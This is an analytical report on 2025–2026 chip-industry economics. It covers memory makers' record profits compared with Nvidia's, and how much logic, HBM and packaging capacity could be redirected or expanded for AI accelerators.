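The price surge has changed which companies earn the most from chips. The table gives each company's latest quarter, which ended in September 2026 for the two Korean companies and in late October for Nvidia. Samsung's figures come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) and cover only its chip division. Dollar amounts for the Korean companies use the exchange rates in the news reports.

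| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit ($ billion) | Profit as % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | 110 | 80 | 72 |
| Nvidia | 116 | 78 | 67 |
| SK Hynix | 79 | 63 | 80 |

Samsung and SK Hynix together earned about $142 billion, nearly twice as much as Nvidia. A year earlier, they had earned about half of Nvidia's $36 billion, even counting all of Samsung's other businesses.

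Broadcom, AMD and other chip designers are very unlikely to close the gap. They would have needed about $65 billion of operating profit in a single quarter, but all designers other than Nvidia earned about $33 billion of net income in the year to September 2025, by Infosys's figures. Including Micron's profits would widen the gap. TSMC's profits don't affect the comparison, because it neither sells memory nor designs AI chips. Memory makers have therefore overtaken AI chip designers in profit, though not all of the memory makers' profit comes from AI.

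Memory made up about 96 percent of the Samsung division's revenue. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* that memory prices rose for every use, led by servers. Phone and PC makers therefore also contributed to the record profits. Samsung's own phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won, or about $450 million, in the same quarter.

In 2024 and 2025, Nvidia's unusually high margins made it very likely that AI's share of industry profit exceeded its share of revenue. This is less certain for 2026 because both memory makers now have higher margins than Nvidia, and part of their revenue comes from memory that no definition counts as AI. Most makers of other non-AI chips probably still earn much lower margins, so AI's share of profit may well still exceed its share of revenue, but by less than before.

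## How much chip production can be redirected to AI

How many more AI chips the industry could make depends on physical inputs, not on revenue or profit. Much of the equipment that makes phone processors can also make AI accelerators, so AI output can grow even while total output stays the same. The room for growth depends on the capacity share, the fraction of an input that AI chips already use:

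growth in AI output = (new capacity share ÷ old capacity share) × growth in total capacity

If AI chips use 12 percent of an input, redirecting all of it to them would multiply AI chip output by about 8. If they already use 90 percent, redirecting the rest would multiply output by only 1.1. Expanding total capacity by 20 percent would raise these multiples to 10 and 1.3. Accelerators need logic, memory and packaging together, so the scarcest of the three limits output.

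A revenue share doesn't work in this formula because it changes with prices. In the earlier example, doubling AI chip prices would cut the apparent room for growth from 3.2 times (1 ÷ 0.315) to 2.1 times (1 ÷ 0.48), even though the factories hadn't changed. Revenue and physical output can also grow at different rates. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* put growth in 2025 at 22 percent for chip revenue and 5.4 percent for silicon wafer shipments.

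The same outlook states that AI chips make up roughly 0.2 percent of all chips sold, which is about 100 times too high. Deloitte estimates 20 million AI chips a year, and 20 million out of 1.05 trillion is 0.002 percent. Deloitte may have used AI's share of wafers by mistake, which Creative Strategies put at less than 0.2 percent for 2024. Even as a share of wafers, the figure is a poor guide to spare capacity, because most of the world's wafers go through older factories that can't make accelerators. The formula doesn't account for this and would give room for 500-fold growth.

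### Early forecasts saw plenty of spare logic

In the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that AI would need 3 to 6 percent of TSMC's advanced logic output that year. He put TSMC's capacity at about 400,000 wafers a month across its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes, and AI's needs at 150,000–300,000 wafers for the year, assuming 35 Nvidia H100 chips per wafer. Excluding 7 nm raised the upper estimate to 10 percent. He expected AI to need about 25 percent of that 2024 capacity in 2026 and all of it in 2028. In the near term, he expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run short first, because they are more specialized to AI and had less existing capacity to draw on.

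In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2023, when some of those lines reportedly ran at only 70 percent of capacity. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, he wrote, it shouldn't need more than about 40 percent of capacity by 2027. He forecast a smaller increase, from 3 million H100-sized chips in 2023 to 25 million in 2027, which would take about 25 percent of 2023 capacity.

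Dean expected chip production to grow 1.65 times a year, limited by packaging and HBM. He assumed that raw capacity for both would double annually, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He expected wafers to become the limit after 2027, slowing growth to about 1.25 times a year. Better chip designs would multiply computing power by a further 1.35 times a year.

### What AI chips used in 2025

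Epoch AI estimated how much of each input went into accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It started with the number of chips each company sold, adjusted for inventory at Nvidia and AMD, and used chip sizes and defect rates to work out what those chips required. It then compared this with total supply, which it estimated differently for each input:

- For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up for other manufacturers, which gave 3.2–3.5 million wafers.
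- For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's size, which gave $31.6 billion.
- For CoWoS, it used analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity, which gave 580,000–625,000 wafers.

The four companies used about 12 percent of the logic but over 90 percent of the HBM and CoWoS. A fuller, quarterly model from Epoch AI gives 10 percent of logic, 90 percent of HBM and 87 percent of CoWoS. The model's cost figures are consistent with its logic share. The four companies' logic cost $7.0 billion, which at about $18,000 a wafer buys 390,000 wafers, or 10 percent of the model's global total of 3.8 million.

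Both HBM figures are shares of value, so they only approximate physical use. The estimates also leave out some AI demand. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* doesn't track chips designed by Meta, Microsoft or Huawei, or the CPUs and networking chips used alongside accelerators.

The formula implies that AI chip production could have grown by a factor of eight to ten in 2025 within the available logic capacity, but only by a factor of about 1.1 within the available HBM and CoWoS. Accelerator production grew much faster than the lower limit because suppliers expanded both HBM and CoWoS. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. As a result, the four companies' share of CoWoS fell from 99 percent in early 2025 to 84 percent by the end of the year. The HBM market nearly doubled, but their share of it still reached 97 percent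 in the fourth quarter.

### Why logic ran short in 2026

By March 2026 the main shortage was in logic. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3, so the largest AI chip designers were moving at about the same time to a process that phone and PC makers already used. In 2025 Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers that Epoch AI tracks.

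These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's 12 percent. Epoch AI counted four companies' accelerators in 2025, when most of Nvidia's chips still used the 5 nm family, and divided by all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues looked at later years, added host CPUs and networking chips, and divided by N3 wafers alone. The denominator makes a large difference because N3 made up only 37 percent of the combined wafers in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, so 60 percent of N3 would have been 22 percent of the combined total.

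| Input | Year | AI's share | Most that redirection alone could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm logic | 2025 | 10–12% | 8–10 times |
| CoWoS | 2025 | 87% to over 90% | 1.1 times |
| HBM | 2025 | about 90% | 1.1 times |
| N3 logic | 2026 | just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| N3 logic | 2027 | 86% | 1.2 times |

Dean's 40 percent ceiling may prove roughly right. If N3 makes up half of combined 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2027, AI's 86 percent share of N3 would be 43 percent of the total, not counting any AI chips still made at 5 nm. But Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, and Chiam and colleagues found that wafers were already limiting it. One process can be severely short even when AI uses a moderate share of all advanced logic, because a chip designed for N3 can't simply move to a 5 nm line.

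### Taking wafers from phones

Phones are the next-largest use of N3, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that they will use 437,000 wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those, or about 109,000 wafers, to AI would yield roughly 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs. It would raise AI's supply of N3 wafers by at most 17 percent, since phones use no more than about two-thirds as many as AI does. Moving 5 percent would yield about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs.

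The Rubin estimate, which implies about six GPUs per wafer, may be conservative. Aschenbrenner's figure of 35 H100s per wafer and Dean's estimate that a Rubin has 2.4 times the area of an H100 imply about 15. Lower yields could explain part of the gap. So could the CPUs and networking chips that accompany each GPU, which also use N3, if the Rubin estimate includes them.

The extra GPUs would also need packaging and memory. At 288 gigabytes each, 0.7 million Rubins would use about 5 percent of the HBM that Chiam and colleagues expected customers to need in 2026. Packaging is less of a problem, since Chiam and colleagues describe CoWoS supply as tight but easing, and companies such as Amkor and Intel offer alternatives.

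Phone makers may not give up many wafers voluntarily. In March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10 percent because of memory prices. Yet TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call. Seasonal phone launches and more expensive 2 nm (N2) wafers probably explain some of the rise, so N3 orders may still have fallen. AI customers do have an advantage in competing for wafers, because their large chips bring TSMC more revenue and most of its growth.

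### Taking memory from phones and PCs

Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 percent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7 percent of all DRAM, measured in bits, which equals nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers would produce only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. For HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026, the ratio is close to four, which reduces the share to about a fifth.

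The same figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of DRAM bits but 22 percent of DRAM wafers, because each bit of HBM takes three times the area. In principle, HBM output could therefore grow more than fourfold if memory makers made nothing else. But AI servers would then have no ordinary memory, which they need in growing amounts. Nvidia's newest racks have 1,536 gigabytes of it for each CPU, three times as much as the previous generation.

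A more realistic cut would free much less capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15 percent, and a 10 percent cut would allow about 11 percent more HBM at the three-to-one ratio. Memory makers had probably already planned for a decline of that size. They also had little reason to switch, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts. AI companies would have to pay more for HBM to get those wafers, and the earliest supply they could renegotiate was for 2027.

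### Can money buy more capacity?

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are optimistic about supply because factories cost little compared with what customers pay for AI chips. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, or $30 billion a year, and they attribute a fifth of its capacity to Nvidia. On that basis, about $6 billion of factory investment supported some $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. Nvidia's earnings that year could have paid for three years of TSMC's investment. The one-fifth figure comes from revenue data. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's share of wafers is lower, which would make the factory cost even smaller.

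Chiam and colleagues stress how long it takes to spend money on new capacity. TSMC can't install more machines until it has more cleanroom space, and in March they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. One reason is that TSMC's investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom had begun in late 2022. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years, including 12–18 months to get machines from ASML, and that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that going from developing a technology to high-volume production takes more than five years.

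TSMC has sharply increased its investment budget in response to demand. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, about twice the annual average in Patel and Dean's figures, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target size, but it is now departing from that practice.

Physical capacity is also growing, but more slowly. In the next table, the N3 figures, the lower N2 figure and the CoWoS plan for 2028 come from 정 (2026), *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*. The higher N2 figure and its growth rate come from 董, *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*. Epoch AI collected the other CoWoS figures from analysts.

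| Wafers a month | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 by mid-2027 |
| N2 | – | 90,000–120,000 | growing 70% a year in 2026–2028 |
| CoWoS | 65,000–75,000 | 90,000–110,000 | 260,000 by end of 2028, under discussion |

If N3 capacity rises steadily between these dates and then levels off, annual output will grow by about a third in 2027. Over the same period, AI's share of N3 is due to rise from 60 to 86 percent, a factor of 1.4. Together, these changes would give AI about 1.9 times as many N3 wafers, and redirection would contribute slightly more than expansion. Total AI chip output would grow more slowly, because some N3 chips will replace accelerators now made at 5 nm. Some of the N3 expansion is also redirection, because TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm.

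The timetable for new factories gives some support to both sides. In April, Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's second Arizona factory would start production in the second half of 2027. By October, after TSMC had raised its budget, the date was the third quarter of 2027, so the project had sped up only slightly. But TSMC also announced another N3 factory in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. That is much faster than Epoch AI's estimate for a new factory, perhaps because TSMC already has a large site in Tainan.

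Memory makers were more cautious at the start of 2026. Deloitte expected investment in DRAM to rise by only 14 percent that year, to $61 billion, though it said higher prices could raise that figure. HBM may therefore remain scarce even when TSMC has enough wafers.

Once AI's share of capacity stops rising, AI chip output can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. Suppose N2 capacity grows by 70 percent a year from 120,000 wafers a month, N3 levels off at 210,000, and 5 nm stays near its 2025 level of about 180,000. TSMC's combined capacity would then grow by about 24 percent a year between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, almost exactly the rate Dean expected after 2027. Creative Strategies gives a slower figure for the whole industry, with capacity at 7 nm and below growing nearly 70 percent through 2028, or about 14 percent a year if the starting point is 2024. That estimate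 dates from before TSMC raised its 2026 budget.

AI chip output could grow faster than chipmaking capacity for some years after 2027 if AI companies also outbid phone makers for N2 wafers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that growth in total AI computing capacity will not slow to 1.25 times a year until 2031. It identifies extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and which only ASML makes, as the main limit. It assumes about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI data centers from 2026 onward. The AI build-out it forecasts requires only a little over 40 percent of that. In principle, redirection could more than double AI output even then, but only if the EUV capacity used for other chips went to AI and HBM and packaging kept pace.
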